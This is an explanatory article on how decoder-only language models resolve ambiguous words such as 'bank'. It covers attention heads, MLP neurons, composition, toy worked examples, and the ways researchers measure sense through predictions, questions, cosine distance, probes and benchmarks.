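# Word-sense disambiguation in language models as the work of interacting circuits

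## What makes "bank" ambiguous, and which parts of a language model could settle it?

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of determining which meaning of a word is in use in a given context. Translation, search and question answering all depend on it. *Word Senses and WordNet* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of translating "bat" into Spanish, which requires *murciélago* for the animal and *bate* for the bat that hits a ball. Programs built for the task take a word, its context and a fixed list of senses, and return one sense from the list. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have no such list, and their basic training is to predict the next piece of text. Yet a good model continues "she rowed to the river bank" and "she paid it into the savings bank" differently, so its processing of the two uses of "bank" must differ somewhere between input and output. Finding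 where that happens, and whether one part of the network is responsible or many, is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow.

### Unrelated senses, related senses and word class

"Bank" can mean an institution that takes deposits or the sloping ground beside a river. The two meanings have nothing to do with each other for a present-day speaker, and linguists call a word of this kind a homonym. But "bank" has a further sense in "the bank is on the corner", where it means the building. That sense is plainly related to the institution, and the same pairing of organisation and building turns up in "school", "university" and "hospital". A word with related senses is a polyseme, so "bank" is a homonym and a polyseme at once, depending on which two senses one compares. (The terms vary. Jurafsky and Martin use "polysemy"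 for any ambiguity of sense, related or not.)

People sense a strong difference between the two kinds of ambiguity. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) wrote short sentences using 28 English nouns and asked online participants to rate on a slider how similar a noun's meaning was in two of them. "Newspaper", for instance, can mean the organization that fires its editor or the printed copy that gets wet in the rain. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs with the same sense averaged 0.89, pairs with related senses 0.73, and pairs with unrelated senses 0.17. The raters therefore judged the related senses of a polyseme to be much more like a single meaning than like unrelated meanings.

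The two kinds of ambiguity are hard to separate. Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, find problems with both of the usual tests, shared origin and felt relatedness. "Flour" and "flower" began as one French loanword, but hardly anyone connects them now, and relatedness comes in degrees with no natural cutoff. Their experiments on human readers best supported a hybrid theory, in which distinct senses lie in a continuous space of meaning. In a language model, a two-position switch would be enough to separate the river sense of "bank" from the money sense. Separating the firm from its building calls for something more like a small shift, and the same components may not produce both.

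"Bank" is also ambiguous in word class. It can be a noun, as in "the bank", or a verb with several senses of its own, such as depositing money and tilting an aircraft. Knowing the word class may not settle the sense, since "the" rules out the verb but the noun could still refer to a river or to money. According to Christopher Manning's lecture slides on assigning words to classes, about 11% of the distinct words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, are ambiguous in word class, but they make up 40% of the words in running text because they tend to be very frequent. Grammar can also indicate the sense. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the pattern "serve as ambassador" marks a different sense of "serve" from "serve red meat", even before one considers what an ambassador is.

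Trott and Bergen report that about 7% of English words are homonyms and 84% are polysemes, figures they take from a 2004 study by Jennifer Rodd and others. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the average noun in WordNet, a large database of English senses, has only 1.23 senses and the average verb 2.16. These findings probably don't conflict, because the WordNet averages count every entry equally. An obscure technical term among its 117,798 nouns counts as much as "bank", for which WordNet lists ten senses as a noun and eight as a verb. Rodd (2026) writes in *Word Meaning* that nearly all common words are ambiguous.

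Even a word with one dictionary sense changes slightly in meaning with its context. Trott and Bergen give the example of a lemon that someone cuts and a lemon that someone juggles. So a language model has to handle ambiguity in nearly every sentence, and it may well process "bank" with the same machinery that fits any word to its context. Rivière and Trott (2025) take this view in *Start Making Sense(s)*, where they treat disambiguation as a special case of contextualisation. Disambiguation is useful to researchers because they can vary the context while keeping the word the same, so any difference inside the model at that word must come from the context.

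### From token to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and this account covers only the decoder-only type used for generating text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts of these models in a notation that suits this question.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has one row in a table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of numbers fixed by training. The row for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about mortgages. *How context enters* (University of New Mexico, 2026) illustrates this with the same word. Some models add a second vector for the token's position in the text, but it contains no information about the neighbouring words. At the input, therefore, the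 model has no information at the position of "bank" about which sense the writer meant.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its state, and the sequence of states at one position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the state rather than replacing it. One addition comes from the layer's attention heads and the other from its feed-forward part, the MLP layer.

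An attention head copies transformed information from earlier tokens into the current token's state, and it does so in two steps that use separate learned weights. The first step determines where the information comes from. The head turns the current state into a query and the state at every available position into a key, and multiplies query by key to get a score for each position. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Writing $x_i$ for the state at the current position, $x_j$ for the state at an available position $j$, and $W_{QK}$ for the combined query and key weights, the attention weight is

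$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \quad j \le i,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and only keeps the scores in a workable range. Take the text "the river bank", with the head at work on "bank", and suppose the scores are 0 for "the", 3 for "river" and 0 for "bank" itself. (The numbers are invented.) Softmax gives "river" a weight of about 0.91 and each of the others about 0.05.

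The second step determines what the head writes. It multiplies each state by another set of weights, the value and output weights $W_{OV}$, and adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights:

$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

In the example, the head's output is mostly a transformed version of the state at "river", which the layer adds to the state at "bank". A large attention weight from "bank" to "river" shows where the output comes from, but not what information it carries. It could carry something about water, or only the fact that the previous word was a noun. The weight also doesn't show why "river" scored so highly. The head may respond to words that bear on meaning, or it may always attend to the previous word.

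The MLP layer acts on each token's state separately and has no access to other positions. Ferrando and colleagues describe it, following earlier work, as a kind of memory made of many units called neurons. Each neuron has an input vector $w^{\text{in}}_u$, which works as a pattern detector, and an output vector $w^{\text{out}}_u$, which the layer adds to the state in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present:

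$$\text{MLP}(x_i) = \sum_u g(x_i \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u.$$

Because the function $g$ is non-linear, a neuron can be nearly inactive when the state contains only "bank" or only river-related information, but respond when it contains both. An MLP layer can use "river" at the position of "bank" only after an attention head has moved information about "river" there, so a single component is unlikely to disambiguate "bank" on its own.

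After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the last position by one more matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. No step outputs a word sense, so if a model has settled the meaning of "bank", the result exists only as a difference in the states and in the predictions that follow from them.

### Why word order matters

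Because of the condition $j \le i$ in the formulas, a decoder-only model computes the state at each token, at every layer, only from that token and the ones before it. In "the river bank", the cue (the word that indicates the sense) comes first, and attention heads can carry it to the target word. In "the bank of the river", the cue comes too late to affect the state at "bank". Given the same preceding text, that state is exactly the same as in "the bank of England", however large or capable the model is, though an earlier sentence mentioning water or money could supply a cue.

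Haber and Poesio encountered this problem when they tried to include GPT-2, a left-to-right model that OpenAI released in 2019. Many of their sentences began with "The" followed by the target word, so GPT-2 gave the target the same vector in each, whatever came afterwards. They dropped GPT-2 from the analysis and kept BERT, an older model in which every token can attend to words on both sides.

GPT-2 can still use a cue that comes after "bank", but only at the position of the cue or later. When the model reaches "river" in "the bank of the river", a head at that position can attend back to "bank" and combine the two words there, or a head at a later token can collect both. The model's next prediction then depends on these later states, while the state at "bank" remains as ambiguous as before. An experimenter who examined only the state at "bank" would wrongly conclude that the model had failed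 to disambiguate the word.

The limit also affects which sentences researchers can use. Rivière and Trott worked with Pythia, a family of open left-to-right models, and 672 sentence pairs in which people had rated how related the two uses of a word were. In that set, the nouns get their sense from the word before them ("marinated lamb" against "friendly lamb") and the verbs from what follows ("broke the promise"), so Rivière and Trott had to leave out the verbs, which left 504 pairs. Their main results therefore concern nouns with the cue directly in front, an order that a left-to-right model can use but not the only one in English. Results from BERT cover the other order, but its heads can attend in both directions, so those results don't automatically apply to the models people now use to generate text.

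### Circuits, features and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on a defined task. For example, a well-known circuit supplies the missing name "Anna" in sentences such as "Anna and Tom came home, and Tom handed the keys to". Circuits don't have sharp boundaries. According to *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, almost all parts of a model normally contribute a bit to any behaviour and some contribute far more, so whoever describes a circuit has to choose which parts to include.

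A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code" or, perhaps, "this bank is beside water". Researchers commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, and that the feature is more strongly present the further the activations lie along that direction. One way to look for such directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features.

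Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see how this impairs the model. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero. Later layers never received a zero there during training, so the damage may partly result from the unfamiliar input. Many researchers therefore prefer to replace the component's output with its average over a range of texts.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. For example, one could run the model on "savings bank", store one head's output at "bank", and substitute it for the same head's output at "bank" in "river bank". If the predictions shift towards loans and deposits, that head's output carries information about the word's sense, and the rest of the model uses it. If they don't change, the head may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for the change. Ferrando and colleagues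 list such compensation as a known weakness of the method.

### One circuit or several parts?

The main question is whether a model contains a disambiguation circuit, meaning a set of components whose function is to work out word senses. Such a circuit would handle "bank", "bat" and "match" alike, and removing it would take away this ability but leave most others intact. The alternative is that no part of the network has this function, and the right sense results from the combined effect of components that do other things. One head carries information from the previous word, another links a noun to its verb, and some MLP neurons respond to combinations that happen to include "river" and "bank". Some would call such a result emergent, though people use that word in more than one way.

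The arithmetic of the transformer makes the second view possible without making it true. Since every component adds its output to the state, the final scores are a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. That looks like a tidy division of labour, but each term depends on a state that earlier components have already altered. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a toy model of two layers and no MLPs, in which each layer does nothing except multiply the state by a fixed matrix, $A_1$ and then $A_2$, and add the result. With $W_U$ for the last matrix, the output for an input $x$ is

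$$f(x) = xW_U + xA_1W_U + xA_2W_U + xA_1A_2W_U.$$

The last term depends on both layers. Ablating the first layer removes it along with the second term, and ablating the second layer removes it along with the third. Adding up the losses from the two separate ablations therefore counts the last term twice, although ablating both layers together removes it only once. This mismatch is the interaction between the layers, and it appears even though this model has no non-linear parts. In a real transformer, softmax and the MLP neurons add many more sources of interaction. Any two connected components will interact to some extent, so the open question is how much of disambiguation depends on interaction.

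Rivière and Trott lean towards the second view. From experiments on two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, they conclude that disambiguation benefits from "a constellation of mechanisms". Some of these, especially in the smaller model, depend heavily on the position and word class of the cue, which is hard to reconcile with a general-purpose sense detector. However, the larger model may contain heads that behave more robustly, and both models are tiny by present standards, so bigger models could still have a more unified mechanism.

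Psychologists had a similar argument about human readers long before transformers existed. In *Lexical Nature of Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, MacDonald, Pearlmutter and Seidenberg (1994) proposed that ambiguity in both words and sentence structures arises from what readers know about individual words, and that the same processes resolve both. The standard assumption had been that the two involved different mechanisms and different kinds of knowledge. Other researchers built small networks to show how such processes might work. Masson (1989), in *Lexical Ambiguity Resolution in a Constraint Satisfaction Network*, used a network in which many simple units raise or lower one another's activity until the whole settles into a stable pattern. Tsuzuki, Kawamoto and Yukihiro (1999), in *A Parallel Distributed Processing Model of Lexical Ambiguity Resolution*, used a related network to model ambiguous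 Japanese nouns and verbs in context. Rodd's *Settling Into Semantic Space* (2020) is a more recent account of human readers.

No single unit in a constraint network of this kind determines the meaning, so these models are a precedent for the second view. They are poor evidence for it, though, because a transformer does not settle on a meaning the way they do. A constraint network can pass activity back and forth for as many cycles as it needs, but a transformer processes each token once, through a fixed number of layers, and the state it computes at "bank" does not change when "river" appears three words later.

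## How can nearby words change what a model computes for "bank"?

Only attention heads and MLP neurons can change the vector for "bank" as it passes through the layers. A made-up network with two heads and one neuron is enough to show how they could work together to produce the right sense.

### What an attention head adds to the state

The matrices $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ in the attention formula are each a product of two smaller matrices:

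$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O.$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) keeps the attention head's four weight matrices separate, which makes it easier to see what the head takes from each word. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce the queries and keys. $W_V$ turns each available state into a shorter vector called a value, and $W_O$ projects the weighted sum of the values back to the full length of the state. In the original 2017 transformer, a state had 512 numbers and a value only 64, so one head could copy only part of what the state at "river" contained.

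Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that which tokens an attention head copies from is separate from what it copies. The state at "bank" affects how strongly the head attends to "river", but what the head copies from "river" depends on "river" alone. If the same head attends equally strongly to "river" from "bed" in "the river bed", it copies the same thing there. So one head can't write a meaning that depends on both words, such as "land beside a river". It can only add something about rivers to a state that already contains something about banks.

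This limit causes visible errors in very small models. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with one layer of attention and no MLPs, looked at which words each head made more likely, and often found these errors. A head that favours "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it can't treat the three words as a unit.

A head's attention weights also have to sum to one, so it can't give every token zero weight. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes use a particular token as a resting position when nothing in the text matches. That token's value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing despite the large attention weight.

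### What an MLP neuron adds to the state

Each neuron in the MLP formula can also have a constant $b$ of its own. With a function called ReLU in the place of $g$, the neuron's activation is

$$n = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i \cdot w^{\text{in}} + b).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a negative $b$ works as a threshold. (Many models use a smoother function, and some, Ferrando and colleagues note, have no constant. A coordinate of the state that always equals one would do the same job.)

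A neuron uses the same weights at every position, so one that responds at "bank" also runs at "the" and "river". A stronger activation adds more of the same vector without changing its direction. But the neuron's threshold can keep it inactive unless two conditions are both met, which a plain sum can't do.

### A small network that disambiguates "bank"

All the numbers in this example are invented. The state has three coordinates, for finance, river and noun, and "bank" starts at (1.0, 0.4, 0). Its finance coordinate is larger than its river coordinate, as one might expect if the finance sense is more common in the training text.

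One head attends to "the" and adds 1.0 to the noun coordinate. The other, the cue head, gives the word before "bank" a score of 2.08 and the other two words a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The value at "river" has a river coordinate of 1.0, so the head adds 0.8 to the river coordinate. The example ignores the small contributions from the other two words. The two heads work in parallel in the same layer, so their order doesn't matter.

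The neuron comes next. It adds the river and noun coordinates and subtracts 1.5, and its output direction is (−1, +1, 0), which lowers finance and raises river. In "the river bank" its activation is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1.2 + 1.0 - 1.5) = 0.7,$$

so it adds (−0.7, +0.7, 0). "The savings bank" goes through the same network with the same weights. The cue head now copies from "savings" and adds 0.8 to finance. River stays at 0.4, and the neuron's sum is −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero.

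| State at "bank" | "the river bank" | "the savings bank" |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (1.0, 0.4, 0) | (1.0, 0.4, 0) |
| With the output of the head on "the" | (1.0, 0.4, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.4, 1.0) |
| With the output of the cue head | (1.0, 1.2, 1.0) | (1.8, 0.4, 1.0) |
| With the output of the neuron | (0.3, 1.9, 1.0) | (1.8, 0.4, 1.0) |
| Result | river leads by 1.6 | finance leads by 1.4 |

### Adding evidence, suppressing a sense and requiring two conditions

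The cue head adds evidence for a sense. In "the river bank", this moves the river sense from 0.6 behind the finance sense to 0.2 ahead, while the finance coordinate does not change. A state can therefore contain evidence for both senses, which is useful when the text is ambiguous.

The neuron suppresses the finance sense by subtracting 0.7 from its score, and it also adds 0.7 to river. The two changes contribute equally to the final lead of 1.6, so an experimenter who measured only the lead couldn't separate them. The experimenter might not be able to separate them from the model's predictions either, because softmax makes the probabilities of all possible next words sum to 1. Raising the score of "mud" therefore lowers the probability of "loan" even if the score of "loan" hasn't changed.

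Because of the neuron's threshold, both changes require a cue and a noun together, which bring the sum of the river and noun coordinates to 2.2. If "bank" follows "the" without a cue, the sum is 1.4, which is too low. In "over rivers, pilots bank", the cue head might still add its 0.8, but "bank" is a verb there, and the sum is only 1.2. "The" is the same in both phrases in the table, so it can't help distinguish the noun senses, but it still affects the outcome in "the river bank" because the neuron would not respond without the noun coordinate.

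The model also arrives at the two senses differently. The river sense needs both the cue head and the neuron to get a clear lead, while the finance sense needs only its initial advantage and the cue. An experiment on one sense of a word may therefore not give the same result for the other.

Researchers often describe attention heads as moving information and MLP layers as combining it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives roughly this description, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says more cautiously that MLP layers are "often treated as" the site of more abstract processing. The example follows this division, but the architecture doesn't require it. The cue head could lower finance directly if $W_O$ had suitable values. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads delete information by reading it from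 the state and writing its negative. Attention also has a conjunction of its own, since a high score requires a query from "bank" to match a key from "river".

### Which steps are certain and which are guesses

Much of the example holds for any decoder-only transformer, trained or not. The word "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, each component can read only certain positions, and every output is added to the state. These facts follow from the formulas, without any experiment.

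The labels on the coordinates are a guess, since the architecture doesn't assign a coordinate to finance. Elhage and colleagues show that one could rotate the space of states, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so individual coordinates need not mean anything. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* treats even the usual assumption that "finance" has its own direction as a hypothesis. A model may also represent more properties than its states have dimensions. The directions for "finance" and "river" would then overlap with many others, so a component that changed one would slightly change the rest.

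A trained model may have a head that attends to cues, or a neuron that responds to nouns near rivers, but this is a guess. Rivière and Trott isolated candidate heads in their Pythia models, but a high attention weight from "bank" to "river" is weak evidence by itself. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review experiments in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing the predictions. They conclude that a pattern can match human intuition without showing what the model uses, and that finding out requires an intervention.

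The example also leaves out the rescaling that real models apply to the state before each attention and MLP step. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Llama 2 divides the state by its root mean square, a measure of the overall size of its numbers. With this division, the neuron's input for a river value of 1.2 would be 1.33 when noun is 0, but 1.12 when noun is 1.0. The head on "the" would therefore weaken the river signal without writing anything to the river coordinate. Kadem and Zheng cite this rescaling and the shared residual stream as reasons why the effect of removing one head can depend on which other heads are present.

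### How one head's output changes what a later head does

Heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, but a head in a later layer can use theirs because it reads states they have already changed. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The earlier output can enter through the later head's query, key or value.

When an earlier head's output enters a later head's query, it changes where the later head attends. For example, if an early head has marked "bank" as a noun, a later head at "bank" can form a query that matches words modifying a noun, such as "river". If "bank" were a verb, as in "they bank their wages", a different query could match the subject instead. The grammatical information would then help the later head find the cue, without itself indicating a sense.

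Changing a word's key also changes whether it matches the query. The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. A first-layer head copies into the state at "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a second-layer head finds a match at "Sally" and raises the score of "Sally" as the next word. Induction heads still attended to the right places in repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. This is good evidence that composition occurs in trained models. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in one model depended on a single earlier head, but after finding a bug in their software, they corrected this to say that two of the induction heads also used another earlier head.

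An induction head could make a model appear to have disambiguated a word when it hasn't. If a text mentions a "bank manager" early on, the head would make "manager" more likely after the next "bank". That continuation fits the money sense, but the head has only repeated an earlier sequence, and none of the model's internal states needs to contain anything about finance.

When the earlier output enters through the value, the later head attends to the same place as before but copies something different from it. Jurafsky and Martin have an example where this could matter: "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank." The cue is nine words before "bank", so a head that always attends to the previous word would find only "the". A head could search the whole sentence for a cue. Alternatively, an early head could copy information from "pond" to "trees", and a later one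 could copy it from "trees" to "bank". The second head would then add

$$a_{\text{bank},\text{trees}}\; a_{\text{trees},\text{pond}}\; x_{\text{pond}}\, W^{(1)}_{OV} W^{(2)}_{OV}$$

to the state at "bank", among other things. With invented attention weights of 0.8 and 0.5, "pond" reaches "bank" with a weight of 0.4, even though no head at "bank" attends to "pond". An experimenter who looked only at the later head would see attention to "trees" and might conclude that the pond played no part. (In the two-layer toy model of Ferrando and colleagues, the term that depends on both layers has this same form.)

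It is uncertain whether models disambiguate words along such routes. Elhage and colleagues tested how much value composition mattered in a two-layer model by holding the attention weights fixed and cutting every path through two successive heads. This had only a small effect on prediction quality. They suspected that these paths matter more in larger models, because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

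### When a later word has to settle the sense

In "the bank of the river was", the example network leaves "bank" at (1.0, 0.4, 1.0). Finance leads by 0.6, and later words can't change that. Jurafsky and Martin describe the same problem for "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where the state may have to contain information about both the chicken and the road until "tired" or "wide" appears.

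A second layer can still make the next prediction reflect the right sense. Suppose "river" starts at (0, 1.0, 0). The head on "the" marks it as a noun, and the neuron, which has the same weights there as at "bank", responds with 0.5 and leaves the state at (−0.5, 1.5, 1.0). If a second-layer head at "was" gives half its attention to "bank" and half to "river" and copies both states unchanged, it adds their average, (0.25, 0.95, 1.0), so the river sense leads by 0.7 at "was".

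The depth of that second head matters because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains, a head reads earlier words as they are at its own depth in the network. It can't use anything the model computes about those words in later layers. A later word can therefore pick up the wrong sense of "bank" even when the cue comes first. In "the river bank", the river sense ends up well ahead at "bank", but a first-layer head at a later word would read the starting vector for "bank", in which the finance sense leads by 0.6.

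Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, propose that real models make mistakes for this reason. In one of their examples, John goes fishing and walks over to the bank, and a model may then wrongly agree that he can make an ATM transaction. They argue that "fishing" has to change what the model computes for "bank" before the words of the question read from it. If those words read from it too early, the model tends to fall back on the wrong sense.

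They tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google. For each of 20 ambiguous words, they wrote a cue such as "I am holding a fishing rod" and asked two yes/no questions with opposite answers, one about each sense. The model had to get both right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. It did almost perfectly on the bare prompts but much worse once they inserted a few unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

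Lepori and colleagues then blocked attention to the cue, which lowered accuracy in the first half of the layers but made little difference after that. They also copied the state at the ambiguous word from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the question tokens could attend to the more developed version in time. Accuracy rose, and it rose by a similar amount when they held the copied state fixed across the layers in between, so extra processing was probably not the reason. Random noise in the state helped only slightly.

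These results are fairly good evidence that order matters in this model, and the pattern recurred in a second open model of similar size. The size of the improvement may be overstated, however, because Lepori and colleagues searched over layers separately for each pair of questions and counted a success if any combination worked (though they also tried the noise many times). They say their hypothesis doesn't cover every such error. The experiments also don't identify which heads carry the cue to "bank", since blocking attention to the cue affects every head in the chosen layers at once.

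## How do researchers tell which sense a model has taken?

A language model doesn't output a word sense, so researchers infer it from something they can measure. They use four main readouts: the next words the model predicts, its answer to a question about meaning, the distance between two of its vectors for the same word, and a classifier trained on its internal states. These readouts can give conflicting results for the same model.

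### Predicted next words

Suppose a model reads "He packed his fishing rod, went to the bank and looked at the". If it gives "water" a much higher probability than "cashier", the prediction fits the river sense of "bank". Researchers often convert a word's probability $p$ into its surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, so a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) uses surprisal to study "may" and "must", which can concern what someone is allowed or obliged to do ("you may leave") or how likely something is ("it may rain").

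Two words are a small sample of what a model predicts. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens in two contexts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t p(t)\,\bigl(\log p(t) - \log q(t)\bigr).$$

Here $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the probabilities of token $t$ in the first and second contexts. The result is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge, but it doesn't show whether the difference is related to word sense.

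A model could also predict "water" without settling the meaning of "bank", because "fishing rod" makes "water" more likely by itself. Researchers can check this by replacing "bank" with "place". If "water" remains just as likely, "bank" contributed little to the prediction. Conversely, a model could resolve the sense without any visible effect on its next word. After "the river bank was", for example, the most likely next words may be "a" and "not", which fit either sense.

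### Answers to a direct question

An experimenter can also ask the model what "bank" means in "The boat stopped near the river bank" and offer "financial institution" and "river side" as answers. Or the experimenter can show the model two sentences and ask whether they use the word in the same way. *Is It JUST Semantics?* (2025) turns the reply into a graded score by computing $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$. The paper mainly studies the word "just", but it includes "bank", with four senses, to check the method. The models separated these four senses clearly.

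A model may answer wrongly because of how the question was asked rather than because it misread the word. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, found that two Gemma 4 models scored 1.14 and 0.82 percentage points lower because they had to reply in a computer-readable format. Models not trained to follow instructions, such as Pythia, may fail the question even if they continue ordinary text correctly. A correct answer also doesn't show where in the network the two senses separated, because it comes after the model has read everything.

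### Distance between two vectors

For this readout, an experimenter takes the state at "bank" in two sentences and measures how far apart the two vectors point. The usual measure is cosine distance:

$$d(h_A, h_B) = 1 - \frac{h_A \cdot h_B}{\lVert h_A \rVert\, \lVert h_B \rVert}.$$

In the made-up network described earlier, "bank" ended at (0.3, 1.9, 1.0) after "river" and at (1.8, 0.4, 1.0) after "savings". The cosine distance between these states is 0.49. If both states also had a fourth coordinate of 10, unrelated to the sense, the cosine distance would fall to 0.02, although the difference between the states would be the same. Scott and colleagues cite evidence that a few dimensions can similarly dominate the cosine in real models.

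No fixed level of cosine similarity indicates a change of sense. In Haber and Poesio's experiment, the smaller version of BERT gave pairs with unrelated senses an average similarity of 0.78, while the larger version gave almost the same value, 0.79, to polysemes used in the same sense.

The vectors also contain information about the rest of the sentence. Garcia (2021) tested this in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* with sets of sentences in four languages, such as "We're going to the airport by coach" and the same sentence with "bus" or "bicycle" in place of "coach". The best models could usually distinguish homonyms, but they gave words with different meanings very similar vectors when the sentences were similar. A large distance between vectors can also mislead, because it may not come from a difference in sense. Scott and colleagues pair "The bank of the river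 was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The clearest cue in both sentences comes after "bank", so a left-to-right model can't use it when computing the vector for "bank". Any distance between the two vectors must come from the word's position and the words before it.

### A classifier trained on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's internal states. To build one for "bank", an experimenter collects the states at "bank" from many sentences whose sense is known, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the others. The simplest kind learns one weight for each coordinate and a constant:

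$$P(\text{river}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

With $w = (-1, 1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, the probe would assign the two states from the made-up network river probabilities of 0.83 and 0.20. A large fourth coordinate would not matter, because training could set its weight to zero. Probes can therefore find differences that barely show up in cosine distance.

A probe's success shows that the states contain information about the sense, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a head copied "river" into a coordinate at "bank" that no later component reads. A probe could be right every time, yet erasing that coordinate wouldn't change any predictions. The probe may also have learned only that the previous word was "river", which is why the test sentences should contain cues that were absent from training, such as "kayak". A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, since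 a simple probe can miss a pattern that depends on several coordinates together. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention such as activation patching, which Scott and colleagues added to their measurements of distance.

### The default-sense problem

The financial sense of "bank" is probably more common in most training text. A model that always favoured it would get half of a balanced test right without using the context, and 90% of a test where 90% of the sentences were about money.

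Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, ran an early test that shows both the default and the effect of context. They took BERT's last-layer vector for "bank" in three sentences and compared it with the vectors for four other words, each in the frame "She sees the …". These are the cosine similarities:

| Compared with | "She sees the bank" | "She swims toward the bank" | "She deposits it at the bank" |
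|---|---|---|---|
| treasury | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| ATM | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| shore | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| beach | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In Lake and Murphy's tests, BERT's vector for "bank" was closest to the financial words when the sentence gave no cue, though "treasury" was barely ahead of "shore". A mention of swimming reversed the order. GPT-2 gave similar results on "bank" but failed on "lead". In "She lifted the lead", BERT's vector moved towards "iron" and "metal", whereas GPT-2's vector was closer to the "advantage" sense in every sentence. If Lake and Murphy had tested only "She scored and took the lead", GPT-2 would have appeared to disambiguate the word.

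Lake and Murphy themselves say the test is not very difficult. It shows that the vector shifts towards the right meaning, but not that the model represents this meaning in detail. Even averaging the vectors of the surrounding words can disambiguate some words.

Balanced pairs control for a model's tendency to default to one sense of a word. The experimenter puts "bank" in one river context and one financial context and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that always chose the financial sense would score zero.

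It also helps to measure how far a cue shifts the model's preference from where it was after a neutral sentence. In an invented example, the log-odds of river words against finance words are −2 after a neutral sentence and −0.5 after a river cue. The model still favours finance, so an accuracy test would count an error, even though the cue moved the model towards the river sense. A model can therefore use the context without using it enough to override its default. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* suggests that model size matters for overriding the default. With more conversational context, the larger of its seven models improved substantially and could apparently override their biases, while small models trained on limited text didn't learn reliable distinctions.

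A third control is to score rare senses separately, since a model that relies on the default will get nearly all of them wrong.

### What test scores mean

CoarseWSD-20 contains 33,566 sentences that use 20 ambiguous nouns, with 53 broad senses in total. For each sentence, the model chooses from a list of senses, and its score is the percentage it gets right. "Bank" has two senses and 1,562 sentences. If most of those sentences used the same sense, a model could score well by always choosing it, so the score means little without knowing how many sentences use each sense.

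In the Word-in-Context (WiC) test, a model reads two sentences and judges whether a word has the same meaning in both. For "She deposited the cheque at the bank" and "The customer opened an account at the bank", the correct answer is "same". Half of the correct answers are "same", so a model that always took "bank" in the financial sense would score 50%. According to Garcia, the best reported human score on datasets of this type is only about 80%.

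Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, turned CoarseWSD-20 into pairs of this kind and tested six open models. Mistral-7B scored 50.00% and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 95.65% on 46 balanced pairs for "bank", without a list of senses or written reasoning. Mistral may have defaulted to one sense, but it would also have scored 50% by always answering "different", an answer that made up 69.1% of responses across all words and models in this setting. Comparing the two sentences was probably part of the difficulty, because the same Mistral model chose the right sense of "bank" 82.22% of the time when given single sentences and a list of senses.

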